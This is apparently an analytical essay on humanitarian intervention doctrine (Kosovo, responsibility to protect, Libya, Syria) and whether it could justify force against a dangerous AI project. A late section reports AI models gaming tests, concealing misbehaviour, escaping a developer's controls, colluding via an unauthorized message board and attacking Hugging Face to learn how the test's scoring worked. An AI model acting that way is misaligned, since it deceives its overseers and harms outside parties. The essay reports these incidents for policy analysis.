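Most of the killing and expulsion in Kosovo came after NATO began bombing. The Commission estimated that fewer than 2,000 civilians died in the thirteen months before the bombing, and that about 10,000 people were killed between 24 March and 19 June 1999, the vast majority of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. Some 863,000 people fled or were forced out of Kosovo, and another 590,000 were displaced within the province. On these rough numbers, the monthly death toll rose about twentyfold. The humanitarian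 case for the war depends heavily on whether the bombing caused that increase.

The Commission found that the bombing "did not provoke" the attacks on civilians but created an environment that made them feasible. Its evidence was that the army, the police and paramilitary groups coordinated with one another and arranged transport for the people they deported. This suggested to the Commission that they had organized the campaign deliberately and were not lashing out at NATO.

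Events just before the war support the finding that the expulsions were organized. In October 1998 Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw part of its forces and admit unarmed international monitors, but by January 1999 its forces had returned to Kosovo in large numbers, with tanks and heavy artillery. On 22 March, two days before the first air strikes, the UN secretary-general urged Yugoslavia to stop its offensive. Press reports later claimed that German intelligence had known of a Serbian plan called Operation Horseshoe to expel the Albanians all at once, but the Commission noted lengthy debate over whether the plan existed. The finding does not depend on it.

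Critics answer that the bombing helped cause the humanitarian crisis. *Security Council Action in the Balkans* (2003), an article in the European Journal of International Law, says in passing that the crisis was sparked by both NATO's air campaign and the fighting between Yugoslav troops and the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), the Albanian guerrilla force that wanted independence.

The timing partly supports this view. International monitors had reduced the violence after October 1998, though it rose again in December. They left Kosovo on 19 March 1999, partly because conditions had become dangerous and partly because NATO was about to bomb. Their departure removed a restraint on Yugoslav forces and a source of information.

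The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Someone can believe both that Yugoslav commanders planned the expulsions and bear the blame for them, and that they could not have carried them out on such a scale without the war. The Commission comes close to conceding this by using the word "feasible". Nobody can establish whether Yugoslavia would have expelled the Albanians anyway, perhaps more slowly, if NATO had done nothing.

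That uncertainty matters less for the third principle, on method, than what NATO could have foreseen. The Commission says that NATO believed a short bombing campaign would make the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, sign the Rambouillet agreement, and that it underestimated "the obvious risk" that his government would attack the Albanians. Several members had expected the bombing to last a few days. If the risk was obvious, it is hard to see how NATO could reasonably have calculated that air strikes alone would protect the people at risk.

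Operation Horseshoe, the alleged plan for a mass expulsion, does not help NATO on this point. If NATO members knew of the plan, they should have prepared for the expulsions, and if they did not, they had less reason to think the expulsions would happen whether or not they bombed. The Commission found that no government had told the UN refugee agency about any such plan in advance. Two days after the bombing began, the agency gave a briefing in Albania with no hint that hundreds of thousands of people were about to arrive. The agency is partly responsible, because in 1998 it declined to join NATO's planning exercises for fear of compromising its neutrality.

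The best defence of the method is that Yugoslavia withdrew its army and police in June and most refugees were home by November. The Commission also pointed out that even a successful negotiation would have left over 90% of Kosovo's population under oppressive rule. A ground invasion might have protected people sooner, but it needed the agreement of every NATO member, which was far from certain. The Commission nevertheless concluded that, to carry out interventions of this kind, governments need forces able to protect civilians on the ground, which NATO had not used during the war.

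The method's grade depends partly on which version of the principle one uses. In chapter 6 the Commission requires a method calculated to end the catastrophe "as rapidly as possible", with specific measures to protect all civilians. In the executive summary it requires only a reasonable chance of ending it. NATO can plausibly claim to have met the looser version, but it did not meet the one in chapter 6, because in March 1999 it had no plan for protecting the people in Kosovo while it put pressure on Belgrade.

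### How NATO fought

The Commission held humanitarian wars to a higher standard than other wars. This makes sense, since a state that kills civilians to protect civilians weakens its own reason for fighting. Under this higher standard, NATO could fail the ninth principle without having broken any law.

NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) for part of the campaign, out of reach of Yugoslav air defences, and lost nobody in combat. Amnesty International argued in June 2000 that the altitude rule made full compliance with the laws of war "virtually impossible". A committee at the UN war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia disagreed. It accepted that a pilot at that height might be unable to identify a target by eye, but concluded that modern technology had let NATO distinguish military from civilian targets in the vast majority of cases.

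The Commission agreed with the tribunal on the law. It added that the altitude rule weakened NATO's humanitarian claim, because the alliance seemed to value its pilots' lives above those of the civilians it had come to save. This is a fair criticism of NATO's priorities, but it doesn't show that flying lower would have saved many civilians. Pilots flying lower would have seen more, but some would have been shot down.

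Cluster bombs are harder to defend. Each one scatters many bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people who come across them later. NATO used them against targets in densely populated areas, and thousands of bomblets remained in the ground in Kosovo and Serbia. The tribunal's committee found that international law did not clearly prohibit cluster bombs. The Commission accepted this but recommended that nobody use them again in a war that claims to be humanitarian.

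It is unclear how many civilians NATO's cluster bombs killed. The Commission attributes more than 500 deaths to them, but it also puts the documented total for all of NATO's bombs and missiles at about 500, and the two figures can hardly both be right.

As the war went on, NATO widened its attacks to bridges, power supplies, broadcasting stations and the offices of political parties in Serbia. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which many lawyers regard as reflecting customary law, an attacker may strike an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Bridges and power stations can qualify, but party offices rarely would. The Commission criticized the attack on Serbian state television in April 1999 and reported evidence that NATO continued some attacks, including one on a railway bridge at Grdelica, after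 realizing that civilians were present.

Bombs also caused serious toxic leaks at industrial sites and oil facilities, though UN investigators thought most of the environmental damage they could document was minor or short-lived. NATO fired about 31,000 rounds tipped with depleted uranium, a dense metal that pierces armour and can leave toxic dust. NATO took five months to answer the UN secretary-general's request for details.

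The Commission still judged that NATO had chosen its targets more selectively than any air force in an earlier war, and that its breaches were relatively minor. It agreed with the tribunal's committee that the evidence gave no basis for charging individuals with crimes.

But the Commission was judging NATO against past wars and the ordinary rule of "military necessity", while its ninth principle requires stricter conduct than ordinary war does. NATO falls short of that stricter standard. The Commission effectively admitted this when it proposed a new protocol with tighter limits for humanitarian wars and asked future interveners to avoid cluster bombs and targets whose destruction could cause serious environmental damage.

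### After the war

In a later report, *Why Conditional Independence*, the Commission held that after the bombing stopped, everyone who had taken part in the intervention had to preserve its legitimacy "through constructive follow-up". On this view, a war that was legitimate in June 1999 could become less legitimate in the years that followed.

For Kosovo's Albanians, the follow-up was impressive at first. Refugees began returning within days after the bombing ended, long before international officials thought it safe. By November, more than 800,000 of about 850,000 had returned, one of the largest and fastest refugee returns in modern history. Aid agencies and governments gave refugees in the camps better conditions than they usually offered refugees in Africa. The UN set up a civilian administration, and a NATO-led force, KFOR, took over security.

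The Serbs and Roma of Kosovo fared much worse. Returning Albanians took revenge on them through beatings, looting and sometimes abduction and murder. The Commission found that more than half of the Serbs had left, either with the departing Yugoslav forces or under pressure later, and called the international community's failure to stop this new wave of ethnic cleansing a major one. That estimate may be too high, since about 130,000 Serbs, perhaps two-thirds of the pre-war number, were still in Kosovo in 2003, though many of them could not return to their own homes.

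Some 40,000 foreign soldiers were in the province while this happened. Many commanders did not regard protecting minorities as part of their job, although British troops under General Mike Jackson did. Police and courts were missing, and governments were slow to send the money they had promised.

The eleventh principle refers to the "whole population" returning to normality, so success for the Albanian majority only partly satisfies it. The society that NATO bombed also included Serbia itself, which came out of the war with damaged infrastructure, an embargo and more repression at home. The Commission called the Serbian people "the main losers".

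### The convictions of 2026

A court judgment has since added to the record of abuses during the war. On 16 September 2026 the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court in The Hague set up under Kosovo's law to try crimes from the conflict, convicted four former KLA leaders. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Hashim Thaçi, who became president of Kosovo after the war, and Jakup Krasniqi received 25 years in prison, Kadri Veseli 18 and Rexhep Selimi 13.

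The judges held the four responsible for the arbitrary detention of 385 people, the torture of 303 and the murder of 96 between April 1998 and 20 June 1999, a period that includes all of NATO's bombing campaign. The victims were Serbs, Roma and Albanians whom the KLA regarded as collaborators or political opponents. The court acquitted all four of crimes against humanity because the prosecution had not proved that the acts were "directed against a civilian population".

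The judgment is not final. Trampe and Stephan (2026), in *Flawed, but Forward*, welcome it as a step towards accountability but criticize its broad reading of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that makes people who share a criminal plan liable for crimes that others commit to carry it out. They think the judgment's legacy will depend on the appeal. The trial took place in what the judges called a "climate of witness intimidation", and some witnesses lied or changed their accounts, so the evidence may be incomplete.

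If the convictions stand, they show that KLA leaders, whose side NATO's bombing helped, ran a system of secret detention and killing during the bombing. That matters for the Commission's third principle, which requires an intervention to protect all civilians, not just those in the persecuted group. In 2000 the Commission had already counted NATO's ambivalent relationship with the KLA against the war and warned that the war had greatly strengthened the Albanian politicians who advocated violence. Thaçi's rise to the presidency is consistent with that warning.

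The convictions do not show that NATO ordered these crimes, took part in them or knew about them, and NATO's conduct was not an issue in the trial. The judges stressed that they were not trying the KLA as an organization, judging whether its struggle was legitimate or weighing its crimes against those of Yugoslav forces. They found about one-hundredth as many murders as the killings the Commission estimated during the bombing, so the judgment does not undermine the case that Albanians faced severe abuse. The judgment also does not settle who carried out the revenge attacks after the war. The court treated incidents after 20 June 1999 as outside its jurisdiction because the armed conflict had ended and they could not be war crimes.

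The court also counts slightly in favour of NATO's members. The European Union, with strong American support, created the task force whose investigation led to the prosecutions, and the United States helped pay for the court. Governments that had fought on the Albanian side were willing to see its leaders tried, although it took 27 years to reach a verdict.

### Does Kosovo pass?

NATO's war was not legitimate by the wording of chapter 6 of *The Kosovo Report*. The Commission said that a legitimate intervention must meet all three thresholds, and the war met those on abuse and aim but not the one on method. Its record on the contextual principles cannot make up for that. NATO did well on collective action and on trying lesser measures, less well on diplomacy and rebuilding, and badly on the stricter rules of conduct.

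Under the looser wording in the executive summary, the war can instead pass all three thresholds and have a moderate degree of legitimacy. This is probably closer to what the Commission believed, since it described the war as both a success and a failure. People who think no alliance could have done better in March 1999 will also be inclined to judge the method leniently.

But the Commission did not reach its verdict by applying these principles. One of its two reasons, that diplomacy had been exhausted, corresponds to a contextual principle, but the Commission doubted in chapter 6 that NATO had fully met it. The other, that the war liberated the Albanians, corresponds to none of the eleven. The principles are about stopping a humanitarian catastrophe, which a war could do without changing who governs the territory.

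One way to reconcile the two is to read the principles as a standard for future interventions, stricter than the one the Commission applied to NATO. This fits the Commission's call for a higher level of protection for civilians in later interventions, although it also offered the framework for evaluating past claims. On this reading, a coalition that invokes Kosovo today should expect to be judged by the eleven principles and could not excuse a poor plan for protecting civilians by pointing out that NATO's was also poor.

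## The responsibility to protect

After Kosovo, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked the General Assembly to settle what states should do when a government massacres its own people and the Security Council cannot agree. If humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty, he said, how should states respond "to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica"? In Rwanda, extremists murdered about 800,000 people in 1994 while UN troops were in the country. At Srebrenica a year later, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys from a town that the UN had declared a safe area.

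The Canadian government and a group of foundations responded in September 2000 by setting up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS). One of its twelve members, Michael Ignatieff, also belonged to the Kosovo Commission. The ICISS report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), proposed that governments stop arguing about a right to intervene and talk instead about a duty to protect people.

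### From a right to a duty

ICISS objected to the phrase "right to intervene" because it put the claims of the intervening states ahead of the needs of the people in danger. The phrase also drew attention to the attack and away from prevention and rebuilding. And it biased the debate, since anyone who opposed a "humanitarian" war could look like an enemy of humanity. Aid organizations strongly opposed applying the word "humanitarian" to military action, so the commissioners dropped it too.

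The argument for a responsibility to protect starts from sovereignty. On this view, a government that claims authority over a territory has a duty to protect the people there from mass killing, rape and starvation. Other states have a fallback duty when the government is unable or unwilling to protect its people or is itself killing them.

The new vocabulary did not change the law. ICISS found too little state practice to claim a new rule of customary law, so it called the responsibility to protect only an "emerging guiding principle". It also conceded that governments would still have to argue over who may act, when, and with what forces.

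### The criteria for force

ICISS proposed six criteria for military intervention. The threshold criterion, *just cause*, requires that serious and irreparable harm be happening or imminent, in the form of large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing. The commissioners put no number on "large scale". They counted deaths that result from a government's neglect or incapacity as well as from its orders, and they did not require genocidal intent. They allowed intervention before the killing starts if there is "clear evidence" that it is likely. They excluded lesser abuses, such as systematic racial discrimination and the jailing of political opponents, for which they thought sanctions might be appropriate.

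*Right intention* means that the main purpose is to halt or avert suffering. Mixed motives are acceptable, and the commissioners thought a government might need to show its voters some national interest to be able to send soldiers. Interveners cannot aim to redraw borders or overthrow a government, although they may have to disable a government's capacity to harm its people. *Last resort* does not require them to try every peaceful option, but they need reasonable grounds to believe that the untried ones would have failed. *Proportional means* limits the scale, duration and intensity of the operation to the minimum needed to protect people.

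The *reasonable prospects* criterion requires a fair chance of success and consequences unlikely to be worse than those of doing nothing. ICISS accepted that this would probably rule out military action against the five permanent members of the Security Council and other major powers, however badly they behaved. It answered the charge of double standards by arguing that states may act where they can even if they cannot act everywhere. The same criterion would rule out force against AI projects in the United States and China, the two leading countries in the field.

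On *right authority*, the ICISS commissioners insisted that interveners ask the Council first in every case. They had "absolutely no doubt" that no better body existed, and they wanted the permanent members to promise not to veto rescue operations where their own vital interests were not at stake. If the Council refused or stalled, interveners could turn to the General Assembly or a regional organization. The commissioners proposed no other route because they thought governments would never agree to recognize interventions that neither the Council nor the Assembly had approved.

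The ICISS report warned the Security Council that if it failed to act in a "conscience-shocking" situation, other states would probably act anyway, perhaps with less restraint. If they succeeded and met all the criteria except Council authorization, the UN's own standing would suffer. The Kosovo Commission had accepted that a coalition could act legitimately after a veto, but ICISS left that possibility out of its criteria. Its members disagreed about how much room to allow for action outside the Council, and the warning seems to be their compromise.

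### What governments agreed in 2005

Heads of state and government took up the idea at the UN World Summit in September 2005. In paragraph 138 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), they accepted that each state must protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Under paragraph 139, if a state does not, other states should first use diplomacy and other peaceful means through the UN. If those are inadequate and the national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people from these crimes, governments are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, in accordance with the Charter and "on a case-by-case basis".

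Governments kept the doctrine's name but cut much of its content. They left out the criteria for force, the promise to restrain the veto and the option of asking the Assembly to support military action. They replaced the threshold of large-scale loss of life with a list of four crimes, and the "unable or unwilling" test with manifest failure, which is harder to show. The Council also decides case by case, so it has no obligation to act.

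UN member states also declined to follow the Kosovo precedent. In 2005, with both commissions' reports available and after six years of argument about NATO's war, they tied collective force to Security Council authorization. Two UN reports had preceded the decision, one by a high-level panel in 2004 and one by Annan in 2005. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, neither asserted any other basis for such force. The General Assembly adopted the text by consensus, so the NATO members that had bombed Yugoslavia accepted it too.

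A defender of NATO's war could reply that paragraph 139 does not expressly forbid force without the Council, so any older right of humanitarian intervention survives. But that right already had little support, and governments had just passed up an obvious chance to recognize it. Sulyok (2014), in *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome*, argues that ICISS devised the new concept partly to push humanitarian intervention to the margins of state practice, and on paper the concept did so.

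### Libya, 2011

In March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council came closest to using the doctrine as governments had written it. It adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution restated the Libyan authorities' own responsibility to protect their population, authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, and ruled out a foreign occupation force.

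Air strikes began two days later and stopped the advance. NATO then took command. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote jointly that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire that month. Gaddafi's government accepted it, but the rebels refused any deal that left him in office. NATO kept bombing until October, when rebels captured and killed him.

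Russia, China and others accused NATO of turning a mandate to protect civilians into one for regime change. NATO's defenders answered that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi commanded the forces attacking them. The 2001 criteria partly support both sides, since they forbid overthrowing a government as an objective but allow interveners to disable its capacity to harm people. The critics are more convincing about the later months, when NATO was helping rebels attack towns that Gaddafi's supporters still held.

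In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Russia was an ally of Syria and might have vetoed the resolution anyway, but the Libyan war gave it an argument that other governments found plausible. A coalition that asked the Council for permission to destroy a data centre would face the same suspicion that it would do more than the Council had allowed, and would probably have to name its targets and accept an end date.

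### Syria and the British position

The United States attacked a Syrian air base in April 2017, and in April 2018 it joined Britain and France in striking Syria after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. The Council had authorized neither operation, so neither could be justified under the 2005 text. As noted in the University of Surrey article on the strikes, the responsibility to protect has no practical use when the Council is deadlocked.

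Britain relied on the older idea instead. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018), published on the day of the strikes, claimed that international law permits humanitarian intervention without the Council on three conditions. There must be convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme and large-scale distress that needs immediate relief. It must be objectively clear that no practicable alternative to force would save lives. The force must be necessary and proportionate to the relief of suffering, and strictly limited in time and scope to that aim. The government's *Chemical weapon use by Syrian regime* (2013) had taken the same position in August 2013, but Parliament refused to approve an attack that year.

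The UK government argued that it had no alternative, citing Russian vetoes, failed diplomacy and sanctions, and the failure of the 2017 strike on Syria to deter further chemical attacks. But if that strike had not protected anyone for long, another limited strike might not either, and the British conditions include no separate test of likely success like the one ICISS proposed.

In *Opinion of Professor Dapo Akande*, the Oxford law professor rejected the British position as an inaccurate account of international law. He contrasted it with the grounds Britain had given for its other recent operations: Security Council authorization in Libya, the Iraqi government's consent to strikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq, and collective self-defence of Iraq for attacks on the group in Syria. His judgement fits most states' reactions to Kosovo.

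### Where the doctrine stands now

Governments still endorse the responsibility to protect but fail to carry it out. Atrocity crimes have increased since 2005, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General's 2025 Report on R2P* (2025). Mediation has had some successes, and Global Issues' *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation* (2025) cites Kenya and The Gambia as examples.

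On 6 July 2026 the General Assembly held its annual debate on the doctrine. Fifty states and two regional organizations spoke, on behalf of 89 countries. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026), the overwhelming majority reaffirmed paragraphs 138 and 139. Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, complained of double standards, particularly over Gaza and the Occupied Palestinian Territory. Most speakers who discussed the Security Council criticized it as paralysed. Cuba was among the few that rejected the doctrine itself, partly on the grounds that there are no clear criteria for who decides when it applies.

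To overcome paralysis in the Security Council, France and Mexico lead an initiative asking its permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. According to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*, 118 states support it. But a permanent member that joined could still veto action against a dangerous AI project without breaking its promise, which covers only mass atrocities.

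Eleven speakers in the debate, on behalf of 18 states, also raised the risks of new technologies, including AI. They worried that AI could be used to commit atrocities, and South Korea warned that new technologies were changing how people incite, plan and commit such crimes. Switzerland, discussing drones, autonomous weapons and military AI, insisted that nobody should use them "to justify permissive interpretations of existing legal obligations". Switzerland was not discussing strikes on data centres, but a government with this view is unlikely to welcome a new exception to the ban on force because of AI.

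### Could the doctrine reach an AI project?

Neither ICISS nor the governments at the 2005 summit considered dangerous AI projects, so applying their texts to one means extrapolating. The British position belongs in the comparison because it is the one a coalition would invoke after a Security Council veto.

| | 2001 report | 2005 summit | British position, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that can justify force | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity | Extreme, large-scale humanitarian distress |
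| Harm without a crime | Included, even some natural disasters | Excluded | Not expressly excluded |
| Harm still to come | Included if imminent, on clear evidence | Prevention by peaceful means; force after manifest failure | Distress must already need urgent relief |
| Permission | Security Council first; no agreed answer if every authorized body refuses | Security Council | None needed |

The 2005 text is the easiest to apply to a dangerous AI project. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, war crimes require an armed conflict, and crimes against humanity require an attack on civilians. A company that trains an AI system and loses control of it has committed none of these, even if millions of people die. The text would apply if a government were building an AI system to exterminate a minority, because the danger would then be genocide.

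The British conditions would not help a coalition much either, because an unfinished training run has caused no distress, and the international community as a whole does not accept that such a run would lead to a catastrophe.

ICISS set broader grounds for force. Among the situations that could justify it, ICISS listed "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes" that cost or threaten many lives, when the state concerned is unwilling or unable to cope or to call for help. It also included large-scale deaths caused by a state's neglect or inability to act. An earlier chapter extended the fallback duty to cases where people outside a state are "directly threatened by actions taking place there". A coalition could combine these passages to argue that a host state is neglecting a danger that threatens a vast number of people, many of them abroad.

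The argument has weak points. ICISS required the harm to be happening or imminent, and experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all. The passage on disasters seems to concern outsiders who bring help after a flood or famine that a government cannot handle, not those who bomb something to prevent a disaster. And ICISS did not repeat the reference to people outside the state when it set out its criteria for force.

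Governments have already debated applying the doctrine to a natural disaster. Cyclone Nargis killed perhaps 130,000 people in Myanmar in May 2008, and the military government kept out most foreign aid workers for weeks. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the Council invoke the responsibility to protect and deliver aid without consent. China and Russia objected, and the Council did not do so. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired ICISS, thought the doctrine would apply only if the generals' obstruction amounted to a crime against humanity. The government eventually agreed to let aid in through a regional organization.

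In a report the following January, Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, warned that stretching the doctrine to climate change, disease or natural disasters would undermine the 2005 agreement. Governments that would not extend it to a disaster that had already killed tens of thousands of people are unlikely to extend it to one that researchers predict.

### A danger to everyone

The doctrine is designed for cases in which a state has failed its own population and other states come to the rescue from relative safety. If an AI project could cause human extinction, the rescuers would be in danger too, and protecting the host state's population would be only a small part of their purpose.

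ICISS completed most of its work before the attacks of September 2001, and it explained in the foreword to its report that its framework was for protecting people in other states. It said that states responding to attacks on their own people needed a different framework, and pointed them to self-defence under Article 51. Under this distinction, a coalition that bombs a data centre to save its own citizens would mostly have to rely on self-defence, which requires it to show an armed attack.

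The coalition could say that it is also protecting the people in the host state, and in a sense it would be. But ICISS suggested judging an intervention partly by whether it has the support of the people it is meant to help. Kosovo's Albanians mostly welcomed NATO. People who live near a data centre may well fear the bombs more than the AI system, and their government would tell them that the project is safe.

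### Has the host state failed a comparable duty?

A coalition could argue by analogy instead of claiming that the doctrine applies directly. Under the responsibility to protect, sovereignty brings duties, and a state that fails in them loses some of its protection from outside interference. ICISS described sovereignty as a responsibility to respect both the rights of people at home and the sovereignty of other states. A host state that lets a project run on its territory when nobody can control the result exposes its own people and other states to a danger they did not accept. The coalition could argue that if a government loses some of its protection when it cannot stop a massacre, it should also lose some when it cannot stop a global catastrophe.

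The duty this argument relies on has some basis in existing law. The ICJ recognized a similar duty in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, when it held Albania responsible for mine explosions that had killed dozens of British sailors. The Court reasoned that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. So a host state that knowingly allows a reckless AI project may well be breaking the law.

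But the same judges condemned the minesweeping, even though Albania had failed in its duty. The law entitled Britain to compensation for the dead sailors but did not let it remove the danger by force. The best reason to want a different rule for AI is that compensation cannot remedy extinction. That is an argument for changing the law, though, and a coalition could not claim that states have already accepted the new rule.

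The 2005 commitment also differs from the duty in the analogy because governments consented to it. Every UN member accepted a responsibility to protect its people from four named crimes, and treaties had already defined all of them except ethnic cleansing. Governments have made no similar promise about AI training, and there is no agreed test for when a project is out of control. In the invented test case, the host state declined to join the treaty and denies that its training run is dangerous. The coalition would be accusing the state of failing in a duty the coalition had defined, based on the coalition's own assessment of the risk.

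A closer precedent may be the claim that a state can use force in self-defence against armed groups in a country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Several states relied on this claim when they attacked the Islamic State group in Syria. However, it is contested, and it depends on an armed attack by the group. It would fit an AI system that had escaped its developers and was attacking other countries' power grids better than it would fit a training run.

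Governments could extend the responsibility to protect openly, by adding catastrophic technological accidents to the four crimes in a new General Assembly resolution. That would answer the complaint that the host never agreed to the duty, at least if the host voted for the resolution. But under the 2005 text, any proposal for force would still go to the Security Council. Unless governments rewrote that part too, the twenty-five states in the example would face the same veto.

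The Council can act against an AI project without the doctrine, because it can treat whatever it chooses as a threat to the peace. ICISS noted that it used this power broadly in the 1990s, for example in response to the largely internal crisis in Somalia. At a high-level debate in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that AI would certainly influence international peace and security (Global Issues, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025). If the permanent members agreed that a project was dangerous enough, they could authorize force against it. If one of them refused, the doctrine would not give the coalition permission to go ahead.

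## Would a dangerous AI project meet the tests on harm, last resort and method?

In the invented test case, twenty-five states want to bomb a 300-megawatt data centre in a country that has declined to join their treaty. To argue that the strike is legitimate, meaning morally justified, they need five premises. Each is open to challenge under at least one of the Kosovo Commission's principles.

| Premise | Principles that test it |
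|---|---|
| The project threatens a grave harm | 1 (severe abuse), 2 (aim of protecting victims) |
| The harm is likely enough to justify acting | 1 (severe abuse) |
| Lesser measures have failed | 4 (peaceful solution), 6 (lesser measures) |
| Force would stop the project | 3 (method) |
| Force would do less harm than it prevents | 3 (method), 9 (stricter conduct), 11 (rebuilding) |

The argument fails if any premise does. The Commission wrote its principles for atrocities, so applying them to an AI project means extrapolating.

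### The harm itself

If a superintelligent system escaped human control and killed everyone, the harm would exceed that of any atrocity in history. But when people are at risk and not yet harmed, the Commission's principle on severe abuse applies only if their state has collapsed. The host state in the example has a working government, so the coalition would need a looser principle than the one the Commission wrote.

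*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, argues that human rights law now includes the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a grave danger before scientists are certain of it. If so, states would have a duty to cooperate against the threat from AI, and a legal defence if anyone challenged their restrictions on AI development. Campaigners could also bring cases before human rights courts, as climate campaigners have done. The argument concerns regulation and lawsuits, so a government could accept it without accepting a right to bomb anyone. Precaution also counts against bombing, because a strike could start a war whose course nobody can predict.

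The coalition could more easily meet the Commission's principle on aims. Its members have banned the same kind of training run at home, so they would not be stopping a competitor in order to build superintelligence first. A state whose own companies were still racing to build it could not make that claim.

### A forecast in place of a record

NATO had to make predictions in 1999 too, and it badly underestimated how long the bombing campaign would last. But governments that doubted its judgement could examine the evidence that Yugoslav forces were killing civilians, such as the monitors' findings at Račak.

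The coalition in the test case has satellite images of a building, which may show cooling equipment and power lines, and shipping records, which may show that AI chips arrived there. To conclude that the project threatens a catastrophe, the coalition has to assume that the chips are being used for the banned training run and not, for example, to answer customers' questions with an existing model. It also has to assume that the finished system would be far more capable than today's systems, and that its developers would lose control of it with disastrous results.

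Suppose, for illustration, that the coalition puts the chances of these at 80%, 10% and 10%, each assuming that the one before it is true. The chance that this run causes a catastrophe is then 0.8%. Someone who saw the same satellite images but thought that the run would almost certainly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, would put the chance close to 80%, about a hundred times higher.

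### What evidence could a coalition hold in 2026?

The best public evidence comes from tests of systems whose developers cooperate. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task had ruled out.

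The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement.

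METR still judged that the model would not make AI research fully automatic, using other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but it depended on help from OpenAI, which gave METR access to the model and its raw reasoning and told METR about incidents inside the company. A coalition would have none of that for a foreign project, and if the training run were still under way, there would be no finished model to test.

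METR also found that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this, since a company that notices minor misconduct would probably notice worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

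This reasoning makes sense for an evaluator, but it would be a dangerous way to decide whether to bomb. A coalition could treat misbehaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of concealment. The host state could then clear itself only by opening its systems to inspectors.

In July 2026, a month after METR's evaluation, AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, caused real damage. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking exercises when they escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published on 26 August.

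The outside investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days of work at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and most of the rest came from an internal OpenAI model.

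The incident shows that AI agents can get past a leading company's controls, work together in large numbers and attack an outside organization. Loss of control on that scale has already happened. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the breach went. The incident also gives a coalition little evidence about a different developer in a different country. If an incident like this were enough to justify force, the first target would be in the United States, where OpenAI is based.

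Expert forecasts are the remaining evidence, and they vary widely. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. They also cite estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher (20%), and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic (10 to 25%). In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 62% either put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10% or gave no figure.

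These forecasts concern AI development as a whole, so they are little help in judging any one training run. They also don't settle how to respond. Amodei holds his estimate while leading a company that builds some of the most advanced AI systems, so people can take the danger seriously without thinking governments should bomb data centres.

### How often would the coalition bomb the wrong site?

Suppose intelligence agencies are watching ten suspected projects, one of which would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. The other nine are harmless. The agencies flag a project as dangerous 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is harmless. A coalition that bombed every flagged project would on average make 0.8 correct strikes (80% of one) and 1.8 mistaken ones (20% of nine). Only 31% of its strikes would hit a dangerous project.

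All the numbers are invented, and the result changes a great deal with them.

| Projects suspected | Truly dangerous | False alarm rate | Correct strikes | Mistaken strikes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 0.8 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 10 | 5 | 20% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
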